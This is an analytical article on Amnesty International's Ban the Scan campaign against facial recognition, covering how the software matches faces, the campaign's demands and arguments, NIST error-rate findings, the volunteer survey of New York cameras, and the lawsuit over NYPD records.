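# Amnesty International's Ban the Scan campaign against facial recognition

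## What the campaign demands and why it asks for a ban

Ban the Scan is a campaign against the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, the monitoring of many people without individual suspicion. Amnesty International launched it in New York City on 26 January 2021 as the start of a global campaign. Amnesty and six other organisations also steer a coalition of New York groups that uses the same name to campaign for city and state laws. The coalition shares Amnesty's argument but also wants to stop landlords, shops and arenas from scanning faces, which Amnesty did not ask for at the launch.

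### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software compares a numerical template of a face with stored templates. According to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software first finds the face in an image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face to a template, and a comparison program gives any two templates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the system reports a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the system should find. The score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person.

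One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's stored template or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. One-to-many identification, the use that the campaign opposes, compares one face with a whole database to find out who the person is. Identification is harder because each extra entry in the database is another chance of a false match.

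Police use one-to-many identification in two ways. Live facial recognition checks the faces of passers-by against a watchlist as a camera films them. Retrospective facial recognition starts from a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera, and searches a database later. Almost no one who passes a live camera is on the watchlist, so false alerts fall on bystanders. For retrospective searches, police have historically set their systems to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, with no minimum similarity score. When the person in the picture is not in the database, every face returned is wrong, and an investigator has to work that out.

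### The launch and the demand

In its launch statement, Amnesty International (2021) called for a "total ban on the use, development, production, and sale" of facial recognition "for mass surveillance purposes" by the police and other government agencies. It also asked for a ban on exports. These bans would apply to both the police and the companies that supply them, and would stop a firm in one country from supplying the technology to another country's security forces.

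The demand applied only to certain purposes and users. It did not cover unlocking a phone, a private shop scanning its customers, or a landlord putting a scanner at the front door. Amnesty did, however, devote part of the same statement to Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn housing complex whose tenants had made their landlord drop a plan for such a scanner in 2019.

In June 2021, Amnesty International (2021) and five partner organisations published an open letter calling for a ban on government and private use of facial recognition in any publicly accessible space where it could enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance. The latter covers surveillance of ethnic or religious minorities, dissidents and other marginalised groups. The proposed ban extends to other biometric identifiers, including a person's gait. The letter focuses on one-to-many identification but makes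 no blanket exception for one-to-one systems, since a central database built to verify identities can later be used to track people. The signatories also wanted courts to refuse facial recognition results as evidence in prosecutions and governments to compensate people harmed by the technology.

The phrase "mass surveillance" fits retrospective searches less easily than live ones, because a detective who searches with a suspect's picture already suspects a particular person. Amnesty International (2020) addressed this in a public statement seven months before the launch, arguing that the surveillance consists in the bulk collection, storage and analysis of the faces of other people, whom the police do not suspect of anything. This argument is persuasive for a database of scraped photographs but weaker for one that holds only police photographs of people under arrest. Amnesty has sometimes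 taken a softer position on retrospective searches. In 2025 it urged Scotland to prohibit live facial recognition but only expressed concerns about retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement*.

### The argument for a ban

Amnesty's first argument for a ban is about privacy. Developers can build their databases by scraping millions of pictures from social media profiles and driver's licences without the consent of the people in them. Clearview AI, whose software many American police forces use, claims to hold more than 70 billion scraped face images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A live system intrudes further, because it must make a template of every passer-by's face to find one person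 on a watchlist.

Amnesty gives two independent reasons for calling facial recognition discriminatory. The first is that its error rates differ between groups. Amnesty's 2020 statement drew on congressional testimony by Charles Romine of NIST, who reported higher rates of false matches for women and for African Americans, and especially for African American women. The second is that Black people are more likely to be in police face databases, as Georgetown University researchers, whom Amnesty also cited, warned in 2016.

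A formula in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) shows how errors and exposure multiply. The expected number of false matches depends on three quantities:

number of false matches = who gets searched × how often the software confuses members of each group × who is in the database

NIST illustrates this with made-up figures. A database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A thousand searches for women who are not in the database then produce about 200 false matches, while a thousand searches for absent men produce about 8. The formula fails for some products, which do not search entry by entry. The same arithmetic supports Amnesty's point about exposure. If a police force searches for Black suspects more often and stores more Black faces, more Black people will be falsely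 matched, even if the software's error rate is the same for every group.

Amnesty argues that correct matches can also cause harm, because Black communities already live under closer police attention and a more accurate system may only intensify it. At the launch press conference, Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, called this "a digital stop and frisk", after the police practice of stopping people in the street, questioning them and sometimes searching them. Amnesty later used a volunteer survey to examine whether cameras are concentrated in Black neighbourhoods.

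Amnesty also argues that facial recognition will deter protest. Many people join a demonstration because they can be anonymous in the crowd, and Amnesty reasons that they will stay away if the police can put a name to every face. Its 2020 statement cites David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who said that communities who suspect surveillance hold back from speaking and associating. The statement also makes a comparison to people who censor themselves online. Both points are reasons to expect deterrence, but neither measures it, and Amnesty did not estimate how many people had stayed at home. The fear does have a basis in events. In August 2020, police came to the door of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser who spoke for the campaign, with a document that matched his face to an Instagram photo.

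Amnesty's argument for a ban applies the human rights test of necessity and proportionality. A state may limit a right such as privacy only if doing so is necessary for a legitimate aim and does no more harm than good. Applying the test usually means weighing how serious the crime is, how many people a particular measure affects, and how long it lasts. Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance is "never" proportionate, so it sees no need to weigh each case. Scanning a crowd means scanning people who are not suspected of a crime, even under a warrant or a time limit.

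The open letter also predicts that once the equipment exists, its owners will find new uses for it, and that no oversight can reliably prevent abuse. The signatories therefore rejected a moratorium, which would pause use of the technology while governments studied it. They thought further study could only confirm that the technology is incompatible with human rights. They also rejected technical compromises such as anonymising the data or processing it inside the camera, because a system can still single out a person without using their name.

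This reasoning has a gap. The signatories of the letter object that no safeguards could "fully eliminate" the threat, which is a stricter standard than proportionality, since proportionality tolerates some harm if the benefit is large enough. Proportionality justifies a ban only if the harm that remains after the best safeguards always exceeds the benefit. The signatories believe it does, but they do not try to show this with figures.

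### What better accuracy would change

A hypothetical example helps separate the objections. A live system scans 50,000 people entering a stadium. Ten of them are on a watchlist, and the system finds nine of them.

| False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 50 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 0.5 | 50,000 |

At the higher error rate, only 9 of about 59 alerts are right, so an officer who trusts the system will mostly stop innocent people. At the lower rate, about 95% of alerts are right, which makes the argument about errors much weaker, but the system still scans the same number of people.

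Software in 2026 is often good enough for this to matter. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten current algorithms. Photographs of him in shadow, and one with his head turned 90 degrees, still brought up the portrait as the top result. He expects a search to succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the search image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Very poor images, many years of ageing, injuries, and searches involving children or twins still cause errors.

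The Federation of American Scientists reports error rates from NIST's 2025 tests. When searching a gallery of 1.6 million police portraits, the best system named a wrong person in about one of every 300 searches for people who were not in the gallery, and missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches. With pictures from a self-service kiosk, the best mugshot system missed about one person in 30. Error rates can be much higher for surveillance stills, but nobody has a large collection of them with known identities to measure the error properly.

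Facial recognition has become more accurate, but its error rates still differ between demographic groups. At the launch, Williams relied on a 2019 federal study by NIST, which found demographic differences in most of the algorithms it tested and 10 to 100 times more false matches among Black women than among white men. In its December 2025 update, NIST still finds that leading algorithms generally produce more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. Poor photography does not explain this, because false match rates differ between groups even in pristine portraits, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. It gives one possible cause as developers training the software on too few faces from some groups.

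The size of the gap depends heavily on the product. After allowing for the make-up of the database, NIST estimates that one algorithm confuses West African women with each other about 4 times as often as it confuses East European women, and another about 60 times as often. Some products show little difference, and NIST advises buyers to set the threshold for whichever group fares worst. The ratios are imperfect because country of birth stands in for ethnicity and estimates for small groups are noisy. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is nearer 1.5 to 1. NIST's measurements deserve more weight because the scientist works for a supplier, but NIST tests with good photographs, so its results cannot settle what happens with police footage.

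Amnesty accepts that accuracy has improved but denies that this helps. The open letter argues that more accurate systems are better instruments of surveillance. This position is consistent, and it means that the case for a permanent ban has to rest on privacy, unequal policing and protest rather than on error. The campaign's publicity nonetheless emphasized error. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan*, a global petition that has since closed, told signers that facial recognition had in some instances been "95% inaccurate", without giving a source. Counting wrong alerts as a share of all alerts can produce a figure that high. In the stadium example at the higher error rate, 85% of alerts are wrong, although the system wrongly flags only one innocent face in a thousand.

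### Whether strict rules would be enough

Police and governments defend facial recognition mainly by pointing to the cases it helps them solve. The Federation of American Scientists lists 2,878 arrests by the New York City Police Department (NYPD) in its first five years of using the technology, 100 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police with fixed cameras, and almost 3,000 missing children identified by police in New Delhi. In 2023 the FBI and a US child protection centre identified or arrested 68 suspected traffickers. These numbers are substantial, but arrest counts do not show how many arrests led to convictions or how many suspects police would have found by other means.

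The open letter calls the security claims questionable and says that any benefit will always be "vastly outweighed" by the violation of rights. It adds that police already have the people and technology to keep the public safe. This argument is weak in the case of missing children, because the letter contains no evidence that older methods find the same children as facial recognition.

A more direct challenge to a ban comes from those who share many of the campaign's concerns but would regulate the technology instead. The Federation of American Scientists recommends audits, warnings when a result is unreliable, and detailed protocols for when officers may search and how they must check a match. It notes that human review alone is not enough, because the software is often better at the task than the reviewer. However, its report does not address mass surveillance, so its case for regulation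 answers the campaign's concerns about error but not those about privacy.

The United Kingdom is debating whether to regulate facial recognition or ban it. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) proposes a durable legal framework under which police could keep using the technology for purposes such as locating and arresting wanted people. Webster (2026), the UK's surveillance camera regulator, supports this approach in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, arguing that a framework can enable responsible use if a meaningful regulatory regime puts principles such as necessity and proportionality into practice. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, criticises both blanket bans and moratoriums in his response to the government.

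Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, stands between the two camps. In Liberty's *Oppose Facial Recognition*, a public petition, it wants police banned from live use on the public and then lists what the law should require "at the very least":

- independent sign-off before each use;
- use only to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or safety, or to find people suspected of serious crimes;
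- watchlists that hold only images strictly relevant to those purposes;
- at least 14 days' public warning.

Liberty says it is seeking what safeguards it can get as a fallback, because the Home Office and the police are committed to live facial recognition. It calls the view that police should never use the technology legitimate. It still wants no facial recognition at protests, and it has told the government that it favours a model inspired by the EU AI Act.

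When the European law was still a draft, Amnesty International's *EUROPE* (2021) said that the proposed safeguards and transparency duties would not meaningfully protect the public, and asked the EU to ban all facial recognition systems used for mass surveillance. Amnesty's general reply to regulators, given in the open letter, is that rules cannot reliably contain a tool whose existence invites wider use.

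Recent British experience gives that prediction some support. Liberty's investigators found hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on police watchlists, and the police could not say exactly how many there were or why they were listed. A regulator would reply that this happened without a dedicated law and is a reason to pass one. But rules cannot fully meet the privacy objection. Liberty's conditions would make live scans rarer and shorten the watchlist, but whenever the police did scan the stadium, 50,000 people would still pass before the camera. Someone who considers a brief scan and deletion a minor intrusion can accept that for the sake of a kidnapped child. Amnesty does not consider it minor, and evidence about error rates will not settle that disagreement.

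### Partners and roles

Amnesty began its New York campaign with local allies who already knew the city's police and politicians. Amnesty International USA's *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call On NYC And NY State* (2021) lists the speakers and supporters at the launch press conference. The most important partner was the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy and civil rights group that sues and lobbies. The Legal Aid Society brought defence lawyers who handle digital evidence, and the New York Civil Liberties Union brought a technology specialist. The Immigrant Defense Project spoke about data that police might pass to federal immigration officers. The National Action Network, Ingram's protest group Warriors in the Garden, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, were also present. S.T.O.P.'s *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers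 Call On NYC And NY State* (2021) adds the New York chapter of the National Lawyers Guild. Williams offered support as a citywide official, and State Senator Brad Hoylman had a bill ready. Amnesty's launch statement also names other partners, including AI for the People, whose founder Mutale Nkonde called police use of the technology a "perpetual line up".

Amnesty itself contributed research, an international membership and a website through which New Yorkers could send comments to the NYPD. It also planned to have Amnesty Decoders, its worldwide network of digital volunteers, map the city's cameras.

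The New York coalition took its present form later. S.T.O.P.'s *17 Civil Rights Groups Launch NYC Campaign To Ban Facial Recognition* (2023) announced a campaign aimed at the City Council in October 2023. S.T.O.P.'s *21 Civil Rights Groups Launch NYS Campaign To Ban Facial Recognition* (2024) announced a second campaign, aimed at the state legislature, in May 2024. The coalition had 27 member organisations in 2026, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. Its steering committee consists of Amnesty, S.T.O.P., the New York Civil Liberties Union, the Legal Aid Society, Fight for the Future, the Surveillance Resistance Lab, and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law at New York University's law school.

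S.T.O.P. described the coalition to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) as a campaign built around two packages of bills, one for the city and one for the state. Its demands therefore cover facial recognition used on New Yorkers in police work, homes, schools, and public accommodations (businesses and venues open to the public).

Abroad, Amnesty worked with different allies, drafting the June 2021 open letter with Access Now, European Digital Rights, Human Rights Watch, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC. Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance* reported that over 175 organisations, activists and researchers had signed by the day of publication. It also directed readers to a campaign near them: Reclaim Your Face in Europe, Project Panoptic in India, and Ban the Scan in New York.

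## The volunteer survey of New York's police cameras

Amnesty claims that facial recognition intensifies the policing of Black neighbourhoods, and testing this requires knowing where the police can film. In September 2020 Amnesty asked the NYPD for documents on its use of the technology. The NYPD refused, comparing the task to looking for a needle in a haystack, according to Amnesty International's *How We Enrolled Seven Thousand Volunteers to Generate Data the NYPD Wouldn't Publish* (2021). Amnesty could not trace the facial recognition searches, so it set out to map the cameras whose footage the police might search.

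### How the volunteers counted cameras

The project, Decode Surveillance NYC, ran for ten weeks in 2021 on Amnesty Decoders, and more than 7,000 people took part. Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) explains what they did. Each volunteer saw a Google Street View panorama of an intersection. They could turn in a full circle, look up and down, and zoom in. They clicked on every surveillance camera they found and recorded whether it was attached to a building, to a streetlight, traffic signal or pole, or to something else. For cameras on lights, signals and poles, they also recorded the type. Amnesty was most interested in dome cameras because they were likely to be the NYPD's Argus cameras.

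Street images rarely show who owns a camera, so Amnesty assumed that cameras on streetlights, traffic signals and poles belonged to a government agency and that cameras on buildings were private. The rule is reasonable, but it cannot distinguish police cameras from the city Department of Transportation's, and it counts cameras on government buildings as private.

Three volunteers independently counted the cameras at each intersection, and Amnesty used the median. If they counted one, one and six cameras, the recorded figure was one. In an early analysis of Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, Amnesty International (2021) found that all three volunteers counted the same number of public cameras at about 75% of intersections. Much of this agreement was easy because most intersections had no public cameras. Volunteers disagreed more often where there were more cameras. Some tagged only one of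 the two cameras on an NYPD box, and others mistook street lamps or mobile phone antennas for cameras.

Amnesty then checked 104 intersections, choosing more of the difficult ones and weighting the results to match the city. Three of the most active volunteers recounted the cameras, and the project lead settled their disagreements. The survey had found between 24% and 46% of the private cameras in this recount (those on buildings) and between 23% and 100% of the public ones (those on lights, signals and poles), using 95% intervals. It therefore probably missed more than half of the private cameras. The sample was too small to show whether it missed almost none of the public cameras or three-quarters of them.

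The recount used street pictures too, so it could not find cameras the pictures did not show. Google took 82% of the pictures in 2019 and a few as early as 2007. The survey also left out expressways and, except at four protest sites, the stretches of street between intersections.

### What they found

Amnesty published the first results on 3 June 2021, when volunteers had covered three of the five boroughs. They had found 15,280 cameras at intersections: 3,590 in Manhattan, 8,220 in Brooklyn and 3,470 in the Bronx. Amnesty named East New York, a mostly Black and Hispanic part of Brooklyn, as the most surveilled neighbourhood, with 577 cameras. That figure is a raw total, and Amnesty's analysts warned that larger neighbourhoods may have more cameras because they have more intersections. For its map, Amnesty divided the totals by the number of intersections. The Global Investigative Journalism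 Network (GIJN) republished the release as *How Thousands of Volunteers & Amnesty International Mapped New York's 15,000 Police Surveillance Cameras*.

In February 2022 Amnesty reported more than 25,500 cameras across the whole city. Volunteers had examined 43,406 intersections and found at least one camera at about a third of them. The total for the first three boroughs had risen to 16,917. Amnesty attributed the changes to more exact locations and a new allocation of intersections to boroughs.

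| Borough | All cameras | Per intersection | On lights, signals or poles | Per intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 3,948 | 1.00 | 724 | 0.18 |
| Brooklyn | 9,232 | 0.89 | 871 | 0.08 |
| The Bronx | 3,737 | 0.60 | 456 | 0.07 |
| Queens | 7,580 | 0.46 | 1,088 | 0.07 |
| Staten Island | 1,035 | 0.16 | 178 | 0.03 |

Almost 87% of the cameras were on buildings and so were probably private. Only 3,317 were on lights, signals or poles, and 2,266 of those were domes, the type most likely to belong to the NYPD or the Department of Transportation. The survey therefore probably found fewer than 2,300 police cameras, less than a tenth of the headline figure.

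Amnesty said in its first release that its total included both public and private cameras, but later accounts soon dropped the distinction. The Bronx Times, in *NYPD must hand over 2,700 surveillance docs on 2020 BLM protests*, reported that the NYPD "has" more than 15,280 cameras. Even Amnesty's partner S.T.O.P. described the cameras as the NYPD's in its *2021 NYC Hikvision Camera Census* (2021).

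### Race, stop-and-frisk and cameras

For the 2022 analysis, Amnesty's statisticians compared the cameras with census data and with the NYPD's records of stops in 2019 and 2020. They did this by census tract, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for statistics. They left out tracts with 250 residents or fewer and used only the cameras they took to be public.

The researchers drew a circle with a radius of 120 metres around each camera, measured how much of each census tract the circles covered, and divided that area by the area of one circle to get an "effective" number of cameras. Two cameras on the same corner count as about one, because they cover nearly the same ground. The researchers then used the tract's population to calculate its camera level per 1,000 residents.

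The main model of police stops was:

log(stops per resident) = a + b × camera level + c × Black or Hispanic share

Here *a* is a constant, while *b* and *c* measure how strongly stops rise with cameras and with the Black or Hispanic share of residents. For this model, the camera level also included coverage within 200 metres of the tract. Both associations were positive and statistically significant in every borough in both years. Tracts with more cameras had more stops even when their racial mix was the same.

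In a simpler model of the four boroughs outside Manhattan, a mostly white tract with no public cameras nearby had about 0.5 stops per 1,000 residents in 2019. Each additional effective camera per 1,000 residents was associated with about 0.5 more stops per 1,000, and a Black or Hispanic majority with about 0.8 more. Together these factors accounted for only 14% of the variation in stop rates between tracts.

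The link between race and cameras was less consistent. The statisticians classed a tract as highly surveilled if it had more than 0.2 effective cameras per 1,000 residents. They then used logistic regression to estimate how a tract's chance of being highly surveilled changed with the Black or Hispanic share of its residents. Their published coefficients imply the chances below. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, and researchers conventionally look for a value under 0.05.

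| Borough | Chance of high surveillance, tract 20% Black or Hispanic | Tract 80% Black or Hispanic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx | 21% | 36% | 0.053 |
| Brooklyn | 38% | 45% | 0.027 |
| Queens | 50% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Manhattan | 49% | 25% | under 0.001 |
| Staten Island | 50% | 73% | 0.082 |

Amnesty announced that areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with a higher proportion of non-white residents had a higher concentration of cameras. The result for the Bronx narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. When the statisticians adjusted for median income, the result for Brooklyn missed it too, with a p-value of 0.065, leaving Queens as the only one of the three that still met it. The method note describes the pattern outside Manhattan as "a small signal". The "non-white" share counted Black and Hispanic residents as a proportion of Black, Hispanic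 and white residents only, so it left out Asian residents.

The clearest result was in Manhattan, where tracts with more Black and Hispanic residents had fewer cameras. Amnesty's press release, *New York City, USA*, does not mention this. The method note suggests that Manhattan is a special case because so many people who live elsewhere pass through it, and cameras may be placed where the crowds are. This is plausible, but in other boroughs too, dividing cameras by residents makes business and industrial areas look heavily watched. The tract with the highest camera level in the city, in Brooklyn, had the equivalent of 2.4 cameras and only 283 residents.

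Crime may explain some of the link between cameras and stops. The link was strong for stops on suspicion of assault, robbery, larceny and illegal weapon possession, which made up 71% of stops, but absent for other suspected crimes. Police may install cameras and stop people in the same places because victims report more of these crimes there. Amnesty's models did not include crime rates, foot traffic or land use, so they cannot test this. John Miller, then an NYPD deputy commissioner, said that victims of violent crime in the city were "overwhelmingly" people of colour and deserved a police response (El-Bawab and Alfonseca, 2022, *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC*).

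That explanation would weaken a claim that the police place cameras because of residents' race, but people in heavily stopped areas still live near more cameras. A tract's average does not measure any individual's exposure, since many people spend their days elsewhere. The statisticians also looked for signs that police stopped people with less justification where there were more cameras, and found none. The share of stops that ended without an arrest, a summons or a weapon did not vary with the camera level, and neither did the relation between a tract's Black population and the share of Black people among those stopped there.

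### Independent camera studies

In *Surveilling Surveillance*, Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021) trained a program, instead of using volunteers, to find cameras in Street View images, and had people check the results. They estimated that New York had about 10,100 cameras visible from the road, less than half of Amnesty's count, although Amnesty believed its own count was too low. The total evidently depends heavily on the counting method. Across ten American cities, they found more cameras in areas with more minority residents, even after allowing for land use, which partly supports Amnesty, though the increase levelled off at a minority share of about 60%.

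A later study by some of the same researchers is harder to reconcile with Amnesty's account. In *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, Dahir, Sheng and colleagues (2025) sampled 100,000 Street View images from 2015 in each of ten large, dense cities, including New York. Their model controlled for reported crime, income, property values, vacant housing and zoning. Cameras were most common in racially diverse neighbourhoods, while neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents had fewer cameras than comparable ones. Over time, cameras increased most where white residents moved into mainly non-white areas. The researchers suspect that white householders use cameras to watch their neighbours, though they had no data on who installed them.

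Dahir and colleagues could not tell police cameras from private ones, and their results combine ten cities. Amnesty's racial analysis covered only New York and used only cameras it took to be public. Private cameras may cluster in diverse neighbourhoods while the NYPD places more of its own in Black and Hispanic ones. Controlling for crime is also debatable, because reported crime depends partly on who calls the police and how they see a neighbourhood. Still, the 2025 study controlled for much more than Amnesty did, and it does not support a general claim that cameras concentrate in Black neighbourhoods.

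### Coverage of protest routes

For *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, Amnesty's researchers also estimated how much of a protester's walk the NYPD's cameras could cover. They plotted sample walking routes to four sites of Black Lives Matter protests in June 2020, such as the route from the nearest subway station to Washington Square Park. They counted only the dome cameras they identified as Argus cameras. The routes to Washington Square Park, City Hall and Times Square were within camera range for about 100% of their length, and the route to Barclays Center in Brooklyn for about 95%.

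These percentages depend on the assumed range of 120 metres. Amnesty did not have the specifications of the NYPD's cameras, so it modelled a commercial camera on sale in 2017. Suppliers of facial recognition software said the software needed a face between 24 and 40 pixels wide, under good conditions. With a 4K camera, a face is 24 pixels wide at about 200 metres, the range Amnesty publicised in 2021, and 40 pixels wide at 120 metres. If the cameras recorded only in HD, the distances would be 100 and 60 metres. At 60 metres, each camera would reach a quarter of the area Amnesty assumed, and coverage of the routes could be much lower.

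Even at the longer range, a camera must point at someone and zoom in to capture a usable image of their face. The circles on Amnesty's map therefore mark where a camera could film a face if an operator aimed it there. The web page makes a stronger claim, that a protester on the Washington Square route "is" under surveillance for approximately the whole journey.

### Cameras and facial recognition

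The survey found cameras, but a camera's appearance does not reveal what anyone does with its footage. The mapping therefore could not show residents "exactly where the technology is being used", although Amnesty's launch statement, *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, had promised that it would. In May 2021, Biometric Update's *Amnesty International logging every CCTV camera in NYC* pointed out that nobody would know how many of the cameras performed facial recognition.

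The NYPD relied on this difference in its reply. "The facial recognition tools are not attached to those cameras," Miller told El-Bawab and Alfonseca. He said the police had not scanned demonstrations and had compared images with mugshots only in cases such as an assault on an officer or serious property damage. He accused Amnesty of cherry-picking data. In 2021 an NYPD spokesperson had told the Daily Dot that facial recognition was a "limited investigation tool".

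Amnesty International responds that the police can run footage from any camera, however old, through facial recognition software. It adds that the NYPD's Domain Awareness System, a surveillance network built with Microsoft, gives officers access to an estimated 20,000 public and private video feeds. Miller and Amnesty can both be right, because Miller was denying live facial recognition, while Amnesty was describing what the police could do by searching recorded footage. The survey supports Amnesty's claim about what is possible. It does not support the statement in Amnesty's press release that its analysis shows how the NYPD's "use" of facial recognition reinforces discriminatory policing, because the analysis contained no data on searches.

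Robert Boyce, a former NYPD chief of detectives who defends the technology, objected that, in his experience, camera footage was often too poor for facial recognition and detectives more often looked for pictures of people on social media. If that was typical, many of the 25,500 cameras added little to what the police could do. But Boyce retired in 2018, and cameras have improved. Amnesty found a commercial model from 2021 that captured three times as much detail at 200 metres as the 2017 camera it had used for its estimates.

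## Police records, wrongful matches and field investigations

The volunteer survey mapped where the police could film people's faces. Only the NYPD's own records could show when and why officers had run facial recognition searches, and Amnesty had requested those records on 15 September 2020, four months before Ban the Scan began.

### The lawsuit

*Amnesty Intl. USA v New York City Police Dept* (2022), the Supreme Court, New York County ruling that eventually decided the case, recounts the history of Amnesty's request under New York's Freedom of Information Law. Amnesty wanted documents on the NYPD's purchases of facial recognition, drones, gait recognition, sound recorders and devices that imitate mobile phone masts between 1 March and 1 September 2020, a period that includes that summer's Black Lives Matter protests. It also asked for guidance on how officers ran face searches and a list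 of gifts from the New York Police Foundation since 2010.

The NYPD refused the whole request on 29 January 2021, three days after the campaign's launch. It cited four exemptions, including one for records that could reveal investigative techniques. When Amnesty appealed, the NYPD dropped all four and argued instead that a request for "all documents" was too vague and would take extraordinary effort to meet. S.T.O.P. and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued on Amnesty's behalf on 15 July 2021.

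In March 2022, on the day its answer to the suit was due, the NYPD released an amended contract with the company Flymotion and records of the foundation's donations. The department said a diligent search for documents on the five kinds of equipment had found only the Flymotion contract. The judge, Laurence Love, wrote that the NYPD "appears to intentionally misinterpret" the request, which also asked how the police used the technology.

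The NYPD also argued that the search was too large. It had searched its email for terms such as "drone" and for the names of about 82 suppliers, and found more than 30 million messages. The search terms were broad, so that total is a poor measure of how many messages concerned surveillance. Lawyers for the two sides then narrowed the request until the NYPD had about 2,700 documents to review.

In his order of 29 July 2022, Love ruled that the NYPD had not established that it fully complied with Amnesty's request for those documents. He ordered Amnesty to resubmit the request. The NYPD then had to release each document, with any necessary redactions, or specify which legal exemption allowed it to withhold the document. Love had not seen the list of documents and made no finding about their contents. Amnesty International UK's *USA* went further than the ruling, saying that the judge had ordered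 the police to share 2,700 documents on facial recognition at the protests and had recognised that the police "broke the law".

The NYPD told Business Insider that it was reviewing the decision, and then appealed. In *Why is the NYPD hiding its surveillance of BLM?* (2022), S.T.O.P. founder Albert Fox Cahn and Matt Mahmoudi, Amnesty's researcher on artificial intelligence, objected that the department was spending more time fighting the request than it would need to review the documents. Amnesty and S.T.O.P. published their initial findings on 13 November 2025, more than five years after the request.

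### What Amnesty found in the records

According to Amnesty International USA (2025), the NYPD spent more than $5 million on facial recognition between 2019 and 17 April 2020, and was spending at least $100,000 more every year. Amnesty also reports that the NYPD stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 because it found the error rate too high. If so, the department gave up its best way of knowing how often its searches matched the wrong person. But Amnesty does not quote the document or define the error rate, and software from 2015 was far less accurate than current products.

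The release describes six dated incidents. For most of them, Amnesty summarises the record in its own words, so the table separates the reported events from Amnesty's interpretation.

| Date | Events, as Amnesty reports them | Amnesty's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Police used facial recognition on people who had used slang about Times Square online, such as "NYE in Times Square is da BOMB" | A violation of free expression that ignored context |
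| 31 December 2019 | Police ran a search for two men at the Times Square celebration after a report that they were not dancing and that one had yelled in "a Middle Eastern language" | Racial profiling |
| 1 February 2020 | Police arrested someone for "FTP" ("fuck the police") graffiti, "seemingly" after identifying them by facial recognition | Selective enforcement against a critic |
| 22 April 2020 | Police used facial recognition to identify two singers in a music video | A virtual line-up based purely on the video's content |
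| 3 June 2020 | Police took an interest in a "controversial protestor on twitter", acknowledged that there was no urgency or threat, and decided to keep monitoring the person's accounts | Targeting of political speech |
| 5 June 2020 | Police used facial recognition to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had posted "cops should die" | Surveillance of a hyperbolic remark |

The case of the two men is the best documented, because Amnesty quotes the report that led to the search. The writer complained that the men "had no females with them" and gave everyone "an uneasy feeling". Amnesty says that searches like this followed unsolicited reports from the public, so the prejudice may have begun with a bystander. The police still acted on the report, although the quoted lines describe no crime.

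The two cases about posts are harder to judge. An officer who saw the word "BOMB" in a post about Times Square on New Year's Eve, or a call for police officers to die, might reasonably have wanted to know who wrote it. Whether a face search was justified depends on what else the officer knew and what happened after the search, which Amnesty does not report. It is also unclear from the release whether the singers were suspects in an investigation, although Amnesty is certain that only the content of their video prompted the search.

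Only the two June incidents date from the protests that prompted the request, and Amnesty does not say that the police used facial recognition in the Twitter case. The findings therefore document one face search of a Black Lives Matter protester, though Amnesty calls them initial and more may emerge. So far, the records are better evidence that officers ran searches on weak grounds than that they identified protesters on a large scale.

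Amnesty says that NYPD officers "conspired" with the US Marshals Service, a federal agency, to hire a controversial facial recognition firm to watch a private Instagram account, in breach of NYPD policy. It does not name the firm or quote the agreement.

Amnesty's release contains no reply from the NYPD. The department generally describes facial recognition as a source of leads for detectives. Its *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy limits searches to arrest and parole photographs and rules out real-time use. The policy would not prevent a search like the one for the two men, because it restricts which photographs officers may search, and officers can still search because of a bystander's suspicion.

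### How many searches the NYPD ran

Amnesty's six incidents come from a much larger number of searches. The campaign often says that the NYPD used facial recognition in 22,000 cases, but its dates for the figure vary. Amnesty International USA wrote "since 2017" in its 2021 release on the camera survey, while Amnesty International later wrote "between 2016 and 2019".

The figure of 22,069 searches comes from a different lawsuit. On 8 October 2019, after a tip about undisclosed biometric surveillance around Times Square, S.T.O.P. asked the NYPD for records. According to S.T.O.P., the NYPD replied that the term "facial recognition" was too ambiguous to allow a response. S.T.O.P. sued in July 2020. S.T.O.P. (2020) reported that the department disclosed the figure in a court filing that October. It covers searches from 8 October 2016 to 8 October 2019, an average of about 20 a day.

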